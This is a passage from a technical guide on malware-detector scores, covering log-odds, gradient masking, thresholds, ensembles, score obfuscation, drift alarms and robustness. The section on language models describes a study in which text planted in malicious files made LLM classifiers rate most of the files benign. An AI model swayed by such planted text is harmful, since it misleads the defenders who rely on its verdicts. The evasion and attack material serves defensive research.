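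The number of files tested limits how low a crossing rate the test can establish. If none of 300 independent files crosses the threshold, the rule of three from the previous section gives a crossing rate of 1% or lower, with 95% confidence. This applies only to the changes tested.

### What the mean change in score hides

The invented results below are for five files. The threshold is -0.6, or log-odds of 1.4, and the tester allowed up to 100 changes.

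| File | Log-odds before | Log-odds after 20 changes | Shift in log-odds | Change in score | Changes needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.1 | 6.1 | 13.0 | 0.004 | 28 |
| B | 16.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 0.013 | 27 |
| C | 14.5 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 0.022 | 27 |
| D | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.0004 | More than 100 |
| E | 5.3 | -2.0 | 7.3 | 1.75 | 11 |

The mean change in score is 0.36, and file E accounts for about 98% of it. Without E, the mean is 0.01, although files A, B and C have each lost at least ten units of log-odds and would pass after seven or eight more changes. File D is the only stable one, but its score looks much like A's.

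The log-odds show the effect more clearly. The median shift is 10.0 and the largest is 13.0, and the median number of changes needed to cross the threshold is 27. A has the largest shift, but E crosses first because it started with less margin. A report therefore needs both the shifts and the number of changes.

Shifts in log-odds aren't directly comparable between models. Temperature scaling, for example, changes the size of every shift, but each file still crosses the equivalent rescaled threshold after the same number of feature changes. To compare two models, a tester should use the number of changes needed to cross the threshold, or the share of each file's margin that a fixed number of changes removes.

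If rounding puts the starting score at exactly -1, the true shift may be larger than the measured one, but the number of changes needed is still exact. A tester should therefore keep adding changes even if the first ones leave the score at -1.

In *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Hrdonka and Jureček (2026) report both an evasion rate and a mean change in confidence. They trained MalConv on 882 ELF programs (ELF is the Linux counterpart of the Windows PE format) and tested it on 160 malicious ones. MalConv detected 155 of the 160 and gave 84% of the 160 a confidence above 0.90. After an automated search for changes to the files, 105 of the 155 (67.74%) evaded detection, and the mean confidence fell by 0.50.

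As in the invented test, the mean of 0.50 could hide shifts in confidence among the near-certain files. The search also stopped adding rounds of changes to a file once its confidence fell below 0.2, so the mean partly depends on that limit.

In one comparison, the mean fall in score and the evasion rate ranked two tests differently. Text from the network's own training files got 105 files through, with a mean fall of 0.493. Text from files outside the training set got 104 through, with a mean fall of 0.522. A difference of one file is too small to show that either source was better, but the reversed ranking shows why a tester shouldn't use the mean in place of the number of files that passed.

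Hrdonka and Jureček also plotted the share of files whose confidence was below each possible threshold. This plot is more useful than the mean, because vendors can look up their own threshold. But on a scale from 0 to 1, confidence values above 0.99 are squeezed into the last hundredth of the axis. With log-odds on the axis, the plot would show how far the scores of near-certain files moved.

Hrdonka and Jureček's other comparisons suggest what the network relied on. Adding text typical of benign programs was most effective, and the text's position in the file made little difference. Adding random data got only six of the 155 files past the network, and replacing code with equivalent code got none past it. The training set was small, and they left for future work deeper tests of whether the changed files still ran.

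### Why a saturated model can look robust

Many tests use the gradient to find effective changes. If the tester calculates the gradient of the score instead of the log-odds, saturation makes it almost disappear:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{1-s^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

At a score of -0.99999999, a feature that changes the log-odds by two per unit appears to change the score by only 0.00000002 per unit. In 32-bit arithmetic, the calculated gradient can be exactly zero. A search that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, so it stops without getting any files past the classifier, and the tester may conclude that the model is robust.

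Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines it as a reduction in the usefulness of a model's gradients, whether or not the developer intended it. The causes include vanishing gradients, randomness during testing, and steps in the model that have no proper gradient. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but a search that relies on gradients can't find the changes that would fool it.

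The best-known example is defensive distillation, a method for protecting neural networks that researchers tested mainly on images. A developer first trains a network that divides its logits, the unbounded outputs for each class, by a temperature such as 100 before squashing them into probabilities. This network then labels the training images with probabilities, and a second network learns to reproduce them at the same temperature. The second network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large as usual, so its outputs become extremely confident when the developer sets the temperature back to 1 for normal use.

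In early tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. On networks that recognised handwritten digits, success fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the method also worked against a second type of attack.

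Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the apparent protection from defensive distillation came from the size of the logits. In their test, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. They modified an existing attack to divide the logits by 100 before calculating gradients, as distillation does during training, and made two other small changes. The attack's success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. They had tuned it for the distilled network, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network more vulnerable, but it shows no sign of protection.

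Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), attributes the failure to rounding. In most cases, the probabilities of the wrong classes were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero, which made the gradients zero too. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that worked from the logits, and these succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

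"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concluded that distillation added almost no value. On one measure of distance, however, the average change needed to fool the classifier rose from 1.76 to 2.2 for digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for small photographs. The second increase makes "almost no value" seem a little strong, although the protection was still far weaker than the originally reported attack success rate of 0.5% had suggested.

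Measuring log-odds avoids the vanishing gradient because the factor $(1-s^2)/2$ drops out. A feature that removes two units of log-odds has the same measured effect at a score of -0.99999999 as in the middle of the scale. If distillation multiplied all log-odds by exactly 100, the log-odds gradient would be larger but point in the same direction.

A search can still fail when it uses log-odds or logits. One older attack that used logits failed on distilled networks because it gave changes that barely affected the result as much weight as changes that mattered. In a network with ten classes, raising a logit from -100 to -90 makes no practical difference if another class is far ahead. Another attack kept failing even after the division by 100, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

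A detector with only two classes has a single log-odds value, so irrelevant classes are not a problem. For a detector with several benign categories, a tester can subtract the highest benign logit from the malware logit. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) used this kind of difference for image classifiers, to make sure saturation was not hiding weaknesses. Its tests kept doubling the number of search steps until accuracy stopped falling, which is a practical way to decide when a search is thorough enough.

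Saturation still affects tests. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in image classifiers for voting data. These classifiers often gave one of their two classes the maximum possible confidence. Limited numerical precision again caused the zero gradients, and a modified loss function overcame the problem. Like malware detectors, these models have two classes and extreme scores, but their inputs are images.

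Scores can also hide changes in the logits after a model has switched its answer. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019), the confidence in a wrong answer reached 100% after a couple of steps, while the logits kept growing. The same can happen with a malware file whose score is already near +1, so the score may not show a vendor how far a repair would have to move the file back.

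If a test hasn't stalled, more search steps should get more files past the detector, at least until the results level off, and a search guided by gradients should do better than one without them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a robust model shouldn't lose much accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack. For a malware detector, a tester can also count how many files have a gradient of exactly zero. If many do, a low evasion rate is not evidence of robustness.

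The search in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* used only the gradient's direction, not its size, so it could work with a tiny gradient but not with one that had rounded to zero. The paper reported the share of files that evaded detection but not the files' starting scores, so we can't tell whether any of the 40% that stayed detected were too saturated for the search to work.

### Language models that state their own confidence

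Some security tools now use language models to read a summary of a file and write a verdict. The models in Choi and colleagues' study also stated a confidence from 0 to 1. They wrote this number as text rather than calculating it by applying a squashing function to the log-odds that the file is malicious. A language model calculates probabilities for its next piece of text, but the probability of writing "0.95" is different from the probability that the file is malware. Converting the stated 0.95 to log-odds would therefore give a number with no known counterpart inside the model.

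Choi and colleagues added text to malicious files that falsely explained their suspicious features as normal parts of a security product, without changing the programs' code or imports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of 50 malicious Windows files as malicious. After the addition, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Text meant only to override the model's instructions changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

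GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 classified none of the 35 files as benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them below "malicious" and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 below it. These counts overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues had selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro had apparently rated nine of its 25 files "suspicious" before the addition.

The stated confidence also fell when the malicious verdict stayed the same, by an average of 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro (ten files) and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7 (20 files). Both falls were statistically significant, and someone who recorded only verdicts would have missed them. But nobody knows how much evidence a fall of 0.074 represents, so these falls can't be ranked against shifts in a conventional detector or used to work out how close a file came to a different verdict.

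The effect depended on the type of file as well as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed from malicious to benign for 16 of 40 malicious Linux files. The other two models again called none benign, and few of their verdicts fell below "malicious". Choi and colleagues suggest that the false explanation suited the Windows files better, because many of the Linux files looked like software for taking over internet-connected devices. They designed the changes to keep the files working but did not run the changed files to check.

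In the main test, each model analysed each file only once. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so part of any change may be variation between runs. A later repeat of the Gemini test gave 29 benign verdicts instead of 30, which suggests that the main result is stable, but small changes in confidence need a closer check. A tester can have the model analyse the original and changed versions of each file several times, then compare the difference between versions with the variation among repeated runs of the same version.

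## How to set thresholds and actions when scores saturate

The stricter the limit on false positives, the closer the threshold gets to -1. A very strict limit can push the threshold into a range where the computer rounds different scores to the same value. Which files the product blocks then depends on that rounding.

### A threshold among rounded scores

The invented table below gives the thresholds for a model that a developer has tested on a million benign files.

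| Limit on false positives | Benign files beyond the threshold | Threshold in log-odds | Threshold as a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.9 | -0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.6 | -0.999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 14.5 | -0.999999 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19.1 | -0.99999999 |

A product that uses 32-bit scores can't apply the last threshold, because it stores every score with log-odds above about 18.0 as exactly -1. It blocks nothing if it only blocks files that score below -1, but including files at -1 also catches those with log-odds between 18.0 and 19.1. If 25 of the benign files have log-odds above 18.0, the false positive rate is 0.0025%, two and a half times the limit. A developer who tested the model in 64-bit arithmetic wouldn't see the problem until the 32-bit product reached customers.

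Setting the threshold on the log-odds makes it possible to separate files whose displayed scores have saturated at the same value. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) reports that lenders usually rescale a model's many-decimal output to match the range and odds of an existing credit score, and often round the result to a whole number. A malware vendor that wants a short number for customers could round the log-odds in the same way. Files at 19.1 and 6.1 would then show as 19 and 6, while a console that runs from -100 to 100 shows -100 for both.

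### When benign files tie at -1

Suppose 0.2% of benign files and 60% of malicious ones score exactly -1.0. A threshold at -1 gives a false positive rate of 0.2%. A threshold above -1 flags the same files and others, and the only stricter option is to block nothing. The company from the first section, which has 1,000 computers and sees about 5,000 new programs a day, would get about ten false alarms a day. A false positive limit of 0.01% would allow one every two days.

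A chart of detection against false positives can hide the gap between available thresholds. The detector has one point at 0% false positives and 0% detection, and the next at 0.2% false positives and 60% detection. Software that draws a straight line between them will report 30% detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To get that result, the product would have to block a random half of the tied files.

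A vendor that still has the log-odds can look for a usable threshold in them. For example, the benign files might have log-odds of at most 25, while much of the malware falls between 25 and 35. Customers who have only the score need other evidence about the tied files, such as a valid signature from a known publisher or the number of other customers who run the program. If this second check cleared 95% of the tied benign files and 5% of the tied malware, the false positive rate would fall to 0.01% and detection to 57%. But attackers will also try to pass the second check, so it shouldn't rely on anything they can easily copy.

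### Targets and results at very low rates

A threshold that meets the false positive limit on one set of files may miss it on the next. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier malware research for choosing thresholds on the test files, which a vendor can't do in practice because the files it will have to classify haven't arrived yet. When Nguyen and colleagues chose thresholds on separate validation files, detection rates changed by more than 30% of their value in some cases, and the error generally grew as the false positive rate fell.

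Their largest experiment used 20 million files from Sophos, with 2.5 million for validation and 4.2 million for testing. The table gives results for two groups of five models, one of decision trees and one of neural networks. The models in each group differed only in the random numbers used in training, and the group's score was the average of their outputs.

| Target false positive rate | Trees: actual rate | Trees: detection | Networks: actual rate | Networks: detection |
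|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18% | 80.6% | 0.87% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.097% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0043% | 23.0% | 0.0089% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.0004% | 9.9% | 0.0004% | 80.2% |

The trees look somewhat worse than the networks at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but at 0.001% they catch only an eighth as much malware. A buyer who needs very few false alarms therefore can't rely on a comparison at 1%. The trees' false-alarm rate also exceeded the 0.1% target by half, even though Nguyen and colleagues had aimed for 90% of each target to leave a margin.

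They then tried to improve the results by measuring how uncertain the models were about each file. If $p_t$ is the probability from model $t$, $\bar p$ is the average, and $H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a probability, the two measures are

$$u_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad u_{\text{disagreement}} = H(\bar p) - u_{\text{noise}}$$

If two models both give 0.5, the noise term is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the noise term is 0.06 and the disagreement is 0.64. The simplest version of the method adds a multiple of each term to the average probability. The multipliers are chosen on the validation files to catch as much malware as possible within the limit.

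In the headline result, detection rose from 69% to 80% at a false positive rate of 0.001%. Nearly all of the gain came from averaging five networks, which reached 80.2% without any adjustment for uncertainty. The best adjustment added 0.2 percentage points. Adjusting for uncertainty helped the tree models more. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, it lowered their actual rate from 0.149% to 0.097% and raised detection slightly.

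Averaging probably works so well at strict thresholds because a single lower score can pull the average below the threshold. If four networks give a benign file a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9, the average is 0.98, well below a threshold of 0.9999. But the adjustment can't separate files that every model scores at exactly 1, because both uncertainty terms are then zero.

Nguyen and colleagues warn against trusting a result if the number of test files multiplied by the desired false positive rate is less than 100. For their own result at 0.001%, the product is only 42. The networks' actual rate at that target came from only 12 benign files, so a few more false alarms would have changed it noticeably. The 80% is still useful as a rough figure.

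Joyce and colleagues report that their EMBER2024 baseline detects 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and give no figure for a lower rate. They read this figure from the curve for the test files, so the threshold was set on the same files used to measure detection. The resulting error should be small because 3,030 benign files score above the threshold. Their 606,000 test files would also be enough to report detection at 0.1% under the rule of 100, since about 303 benign files would score above that threshold, but not at 0.01%, where only about 30 would.

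EMBER2024 also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. On these files and the 303,000 benign test files, the baseline had a ROC AUC of 0.954, meaning that a random challenge file had a 95.4% chance of getting a more malicious score than a random benign one. On average, about 14,000 benign files still scored as more malicious than each challenge file. The baseline's PR AUC, which also takes into account the share of flagged files that are malicious, was 0.57 (1 is perfect, and random ranking would give 0.02). It was 0.90 on malware from families missing from the training data. A strict threshold could therefore miss many of the files that other products had also missed, which are the ones customers most need a classifier to catch.

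### Quarantine and the order of alerts

Different actions need different thresholds. Automatic quarantine can stop a program that a whole company uses, so it needs a strict threshold. An alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, and recording the score for later uses almost no resources. If all three actions share a threshold, the system will either quarantine too many programs or record too few scores.

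Vendors need to recalculate these thresholds for every new model. Sift Science's *Models in Disguise*, a post on the company's fraud scores, describes the risk that a model change will shift the score distribution and force customers to revisit their automated actions. Sift wanted scores to shift only when the incoming data changed. A malware vendor could pursue a similar goal by mapping each new score to the old score with the same false positive rate. The mapping doesn't work for files tied at -1, since they must all be mapped to the same score.

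Sorting alerts by score puts the most obvious malware, such as another copy of WannaCry, at the top. The product has usually blocked these files already, so an analyst can add little. An attacker can also fill the top of the list by sending old malware that is certain to score near -1.

Uncertainty may be a better guide to where analysts should look. Nguyen and colleagues examined 363 test files from families absent from the training data. Two of their three model types were mostly more uncertain about these files than about familiar malware. The exception was logistic regression, probably because such a simple model leaves little room for disagreement. Among alerts tied at -1, analysts can start with the files that have already run or reached the most computers.

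### One certain model and two doubtful ones

Many products combine several models, and a saturated score can dominate the result. Suppose one model gives a file log-odds of 14.5 and two others give it -1 each. Averaging the log-odds gives

$$\frac{14.5-1-1}{3} = 4.17, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4.17}} \approx 98\%$$

The three probabilities are 99.99995%, 27% and 27%, and their average is 51%. With the -0.6 threshold in BlackBerry's guide, which corresponds to 80% here, the product allows the file at the 51% average and blocks it in the other case.

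Models trained on the same files with the same features make many of the same mistakes, so their log-odds can't simply be added. If the models were well calibrated and independent, and malicious and benign files were equally common, adding would be valid. The total would be 12.5, so even 98% would be too low. The 14.5 may also be too high. In the invented calibration test, files scored at 14.5 or more had an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to log-odds of 6.9. Using 6.9 instead lowers the average to 1.6, or 84%.

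A single model can shift an average of log-odds by any amount, so an attacker may need to fool only one. If two models give a file log-odds of 4.0, or a 98% chance of being malicious, and the attacker drives the third to -14.5, the average log-odds is -2.2, or 10%. The average probability is 65%. Both are below the 80% threshold, so the product would not block the file using either average. The median log-odds stays at 4.0, so the product would block the file using the median.

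The median can also discard a correct warning from a single model. In the first example it is -1, even though the one model with a high score might have detected something real. A compromise is to cap each model's log-odds at the highest level that tests have supported, and then average them. With a cap of 6.9, the attacked file gets an average of 0.4, or 59%. The file still passes, so a product likely to face attacks on single models needs the median or a rule that lets any two models block a file.

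### Letting confident files skip analysis

The strongest argument for trusting extreme scores is that it saves computing time. A detector that handles millions of files can't run every available check on each one. Most files are easy, and a confident verdict on an easy file is usually right, so skipping further checks on those files leaves more time for the difficult ones.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) built a defence on this argument in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*. A neural network scores each file ten times with some of its units randomly switched off, and the variance of the scores measures its uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, the system keeps the network's verdict. Otherwise, a second model examines the file's byte counts, imports, section headers and entry point, and the system blends the two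 models' results. The system also stores features with fewer digits when uncertainty is high, so that rounding is more likely to remove small changes.

Tests on 800,000 files from the EMBER collection compared the design with defences that treat every file alike:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Malware detected, no attack | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 93.0% | 1 |
| Trust-Based Raw Override with reduced digits | 34.4% | 93.0% | 1.76 |
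| Chunk smoothing | 43.3% | 90.3% | 4 |
| Adversarial training | 28.6% | 91.8% | 10 |

The design stopped more than half of the attacks that had previously worked, without reducing ordinary detection. Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training data, stopped more attacks but required over five times the resources. If attacked files usually end up near the boundary between malicious and benign, a vendor has good reason to focus its effort there.

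The argument fails if attackers can make a file look confidently benign, because the system then gives that file the least scrutiny. One of the attacks tested, Carlini and Wagner's, has a setting for how far past the boundary a changed file must go. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi set it to zero, so the attack searched for files that barely crossed, which are the ones the extra check is most likely to catch. A higher setting would have tested whether files could get far enough past the boundary to skip the check. Skylight's changed copy of Mimikatz, for example, went far past the boundary, with a score of +0.9998944.

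Chaudhary and Doppalpudi tested their defence against an attack designed around it. That attack succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the lower figure suggests that the designed attack did not find the best changes.

Saturation can also prevent a system like this from detecting uncertainty. If the ten log-odds for a file range from -6 to -12, the probabilities all lie between 0.000006 and 0.0025, and their variance is about a millionth. The system then treats the file as certain even though its log-odds span six units. It's not entirely clear from the published settings how the software measures variance, because the upper cut-off is 0.3 and the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25.

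Chaudhary and Doppalpudi don't state a false positive rate, but their accuracy and detection figures imply that the system flagged roughly 9% to 11% of benign files. At that rate, the company with 5,000 new programs a day would get about 500 false alarms daily. A commercial product would need a stricter threshold, and the results may be quite different there.

Vendors can keep most of the savings and reduce the risk by fully analysing a random sample of the files that would otherwise skip the check. With a 1% sample, an attacker who sends 500 different files has a 99% chance of having at least one analysed. An attacker who sends a single file has a 1% chance, so sampling protects against large campaigns but does very little against targeted attacks. Skipping the check is safer for files scored as almost certainly malicious, because attackers rarely want their files blocked.

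### What a visible score gives an attacker

An attacker can also learn from the score itself. Suppose the earlier file scores -0.99999999, and 20 of 100 possible changes would each remove one unit of log-odds, moving the score to about -0.99999997. An attacker who sees eight decimals can find all 20 by testing each change separately. If the classifier returned only verdicts, all 100 tests would return "malware", because no single change brings the score near the threshold.

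In their US patent *Machine Learning Model Score Obfuscation Using Step Function, Position-Dependent Noise* (2021), Buckingham and Beveridge describe this trial and error and propose to disrupt it by changing the score before anyone sees it. They filed the application in April 2019, three months before Skylight published its attack. Their second patent, from September 2021, continues the first. Both patents list Cylance as the owner at the time of grant, though ownership may have changed since.

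One version of the method cuts the range of scores into many small sections and assigns each a random position on the same side of the verdict boundary. A small improvement might then look like a large setback. Another version adds a wave to the score:

$$F(s) = s + A\sin(Bs)$$

Here $A$ sets the size of the noise and $B$ sets how quickly it varies. The slope of this function is $1 + AB\cos(Bs)$. If $AB$ is less than 1, the slope is always positive, so any change that improves the true score for the attacker also improves the displayed score. With $A$ = 0.05 and $B$ = 10, for example, the displayed scores differ from the true ones, but an attacker can still use them to tell which changes help. $AB$ has to be well above 1 for the noise to mislead anyone.

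Scrambling scores also limits customers, who can't sort alerts by them, check their calibration or measure how far a change moved a file. The method keeps scores on the correct side of the vendor's boundary, but a customer who sets a different threshold, such as -0.8, will see files move across it at random. Buckingham and Beveridge suggest giving legitimate users the mapping so that they can recover the true score. *Machine learning model score obfuscation using coordinated interleaving* (2023), a related patent, hides the digits of the real score among those of a decoy number. Either approach works only while the mapping stays secret.

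Rounding is simpler and affects customers less. It hides a lot about saturated files but very little about files near the threshold. Lowering a file's log-odds from 2.5 to 1.5 changes its console score from -85 to -64, so attackers get the clearest feedback on the files that need the fewest changes to evade detection.

Withholding the score altogether doesn't stop an attacker either. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi tried an attack that uses scores, which succeeded 24.3% of the time with an average of 2,847 queries, and one that needs only verdicts, which succeeded 18.7% of the time with an average of 1,923. The attacks differ in other ways and had different query limits, but the result suggests that hiding scores made evasion harder without preventing it. A vendor can also notice and block an attack more easily when it takes thousands of queries.

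None of this helps if the attacker has a copy of the model, as Skylight did. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that, in internal tests at the security firm TrustedSec, language models cut the time needed to study on-device scoring logic from weeks to days.

### Evasion without setting off a drift alarm

Vendors can also watch the scores of all incoming files for signs of an attack. A drift alarm compares the distribution of scores between two periods, so it works before anyone has labelled the new files. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested whether modified malware could get past a classifier without disturbing this distribution.

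Their neural network used 2,381 features and was more than 95% accurate on a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files. The attacker knew the whole model and could change every feature by a limited amount. One measure of drift was the population stability index (PSI), which divides the scores into bins:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (c_b-r_b)\ln\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

Here $r_b$ and $c_b$ are the shares of unchanged and changed malware in bin $b$. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a negligible shift and one above 0.25 a major shift. Acharya and Zhang compared an ordinary attack with three that also penalised differences between the changed files and the originals. In the results below, the attacks could change each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation.

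| Penalty on differences | Malware classified as benign | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied to each file | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, applied to groups of files | 58.5% | 0.299 |
| Straight-line distance, applied to each file | 3.1% | 0.076 |

The only attack that kept drift negligible had a success rate of just 3.1%. Even that may be too high, because it counts every malicious file classified as benign after the change, including any that the network had already missed. Doubling the permitted change raised the group-penalty attack's success rate to 94.9%, with a PSI of 0.333. Acharya and Zhang conclude that attackers can't combine high success with low drift. They changed only feature vectors, so it isn't clear how many of these changes an attacker could make in a working file.

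The comparison also assumes that the attacker changes all the malware. Acharya and Zhang also measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If an attacker changes only 1% of the malware, the gap shrinks to 1% of its size, so it can't exceed 0.01 even if every changed file goes from -1 to +1. That is less than the 0.0183 they measured for one of their undetected attacks. A drift alarm could therefore detect a campaign that makes up most of the month's malware but miss one with a few hundred files. The benign files in a real stream make the gap smaller still.

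Saturation can also hide score changes from the alarm. Suppose the alarm uses ten equal bins for probabilities from 0 to 1, and a campaign lowers its files' log-odds from 19.1 to 6.1. Every file stays in the top bin, so the PSI is exactly zero, although the files have lost most of their margin. Bins based on log-odds would show the change before any file crossed the threshold. Comparing scores separately for each customer or malware family would also make small campaigns easier to detect, but smaller groups vary more by chance and would set off more false alarms.

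## How to make a score harder to move

To make a score harder to move, a developer has to change the model's features, its weights or the files it trains on, or add protection that doesn't depend on the model. Most of these changes lower detection or raise false alarms. Watching for drift can reveal that attackers are moving scores, but it doesn't make the scores harder to move.

### Removing features that are cheap to change

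The simplest repair is to stop using features that an attacker can easily change, as Cylance did with some of its features in 2019, but it is difficult to decide which features those are. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined 13 groups of features from an earlier detector. The features came from VirusTotal reports and included behaviour recorded in a virtual machine. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, and kept those that an attacker could easily change in only one direction or not at all. They kept all or part of eight groups, which cut the number of features from about 200,000 to about 100,000.

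| Features | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Header metadata, entropy, resources | Dropped | Easy to change |
| Network addresses contacted | Dropped | The attacker can move to another server |
| Names of packers | Merged into one yes/no feature | Attackers can switch packers, but usually have a reason to keep using one |
| Functions imported at the start or while running | Merged | A program can load the same function either way |
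| Digital signatures | Kept for trusted signers only | Anyone can sign a file with a new key |
| Files opened, read or written | Kept | Extra operations are easy to add, but the malware may need the existing ones |

Merging is useful because it keeps some of the information. A detector that records only whether a file is packed can't tell one packer from another, but an attacker gains nothing by switching packers.

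A developer can also cap a group of features instead of removing it. Suppose all of a file's text strings together can lower its log-odds by at most 3. The file at -0.99999999 has a margin of 17.7 units, so added text alone could not move it past the threshold. The cap would also limit how far a game's text could lower its log-odds, so some of the false alarms that the strings had prevented might return.

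Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, measured the effect of stricter feature selection. They chose 40 features that are hard to change without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions, and compared them with the thousands of features in EMBER. The training set had 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files, and the malicious test files came from other families. For each model, they took 200 malicious files that it had detected and ran eight automated attacks on each file, limited to 60 seconds per attack. A file withstood the test only if all eight attacks failed.

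With EMBER features, 81% of the files withstood the attacks on a random forest, compared with 98.5% with the 40 chosen features. The ROC AUC, which measures how well the scores rank malicious files above benign ones, fell only from 96.2% to 94.6%. Gimenez and colleagues considered this the best compromise among the models they tested without a special defence. But the AUC covers all thresholds, and a vendor needs to know how the model performs at very low false positive rates. The test had 4,611 benign files, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would correspond to about five of them, too few to measure reliably how much detection is lost at that rate.

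Besides removing features, the developer has to limit how much the remaining ones can affect the score. Gimenez and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter almost any static feature by adding useless content to a file, so removing features isn't enough.

### Spreading the weight over many features

If a score depends mostly on a few features, an attacker needs to change only those. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this in Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin uses a support vector machine (SVM), a linear model trained to find the widest gap between the two classes. Like the toy classifier, it adds up weights, and it flags an app if the total is 0 or higher. The total isn't a log-odds value, but the same arithmetic applies. Their version, Sec-SVM, sets upper and lower limits on every weight during training.

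For example, suppose an app has a total of 3.9 and an attacker can add ten features that count as benign. In an ordinary model, two of them have weights of -2.5 and -1.5, and the other eight have weights of -0.125 each. Adding the first two features brings the total to -0.1, and the app passes. In a model that limits the size of each weight to 0.5, all ten features have weights of -0.5. The ten weights still add up to -5, but the attacker now needs eight changes instead of two.

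In general, if the margin is $m$ and no weight is larger than $w_{\max}$ in either direction, the number of yes/no features that an attacker must change, $k$, is at least

$$k \ge \frac{m}{w_{\max}}$$

With a margin of 17.7, the attacker needs at least eight changes if the limit on each weight is 2.5, and at least 36 if it is 0.5. The limit helps only if training makes up the lost weight with other features. Simply dividing every weight by five would also divide the margin by five, so the attacker would need as many changes as before, as with temperature scaling.

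Demontis and colleagues tested the method on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, with 10,000 yes/no features. They set the false positive rate at 1% and assumed that the attacker knew the whole model. Changing two features cut ordinary Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while cutting Sec-SVM's to 60% took 15 changes. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary model and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. They describe the improvement as about tenfold, but 15 changes is only 7.5 times as many as two.

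Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than ordinary Drebin. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) attributes this to the ordinary SVM giving too much weight to a subset of features. The researchers built their own Sec-SVM and checked the result with Demontis and colleagues. At each training step, their version cuts back any weight that exceeds the limit, so a developer can add the method to an existing linear model without much work.

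Demontis and colleagues also trained a version using only features from the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. They assumed that an attacker could add entries to the manifest but not remove any. This version detected significantly less malware even without an attack, so in this case removing features reduced detection more than spreading the weight did.

Sec-SVM still fails if the attacker changes enough features. When Demontis and colleagues changed many features to imitate benign apps, the malicious feature vectors became almost identical to benign ones, and no choice of weights could have separated them. They argue that so many changes might break the app or leave traces of tampering, but they changed only feature vectors, not actual apps, so they didn't measure how often this would happen.

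### Why added content can't lower a monotone model's log-odds

A monotone classifier rules out one kind of evasion completely. It relies on two conditions. The permitted additions must leave every feature the same or raise it, and the model's log-odds of malicious must never fall when a feature rises. If $x$ is the file's feature vector before the additions and $x'$ the vector afterwards, the first condition means that $x'_i \ge x_i$ for every feature. In a linear model, the second condition means that no weight is negative, so

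$$L(x') - L(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(x'_i - x_i) \ge 0$$

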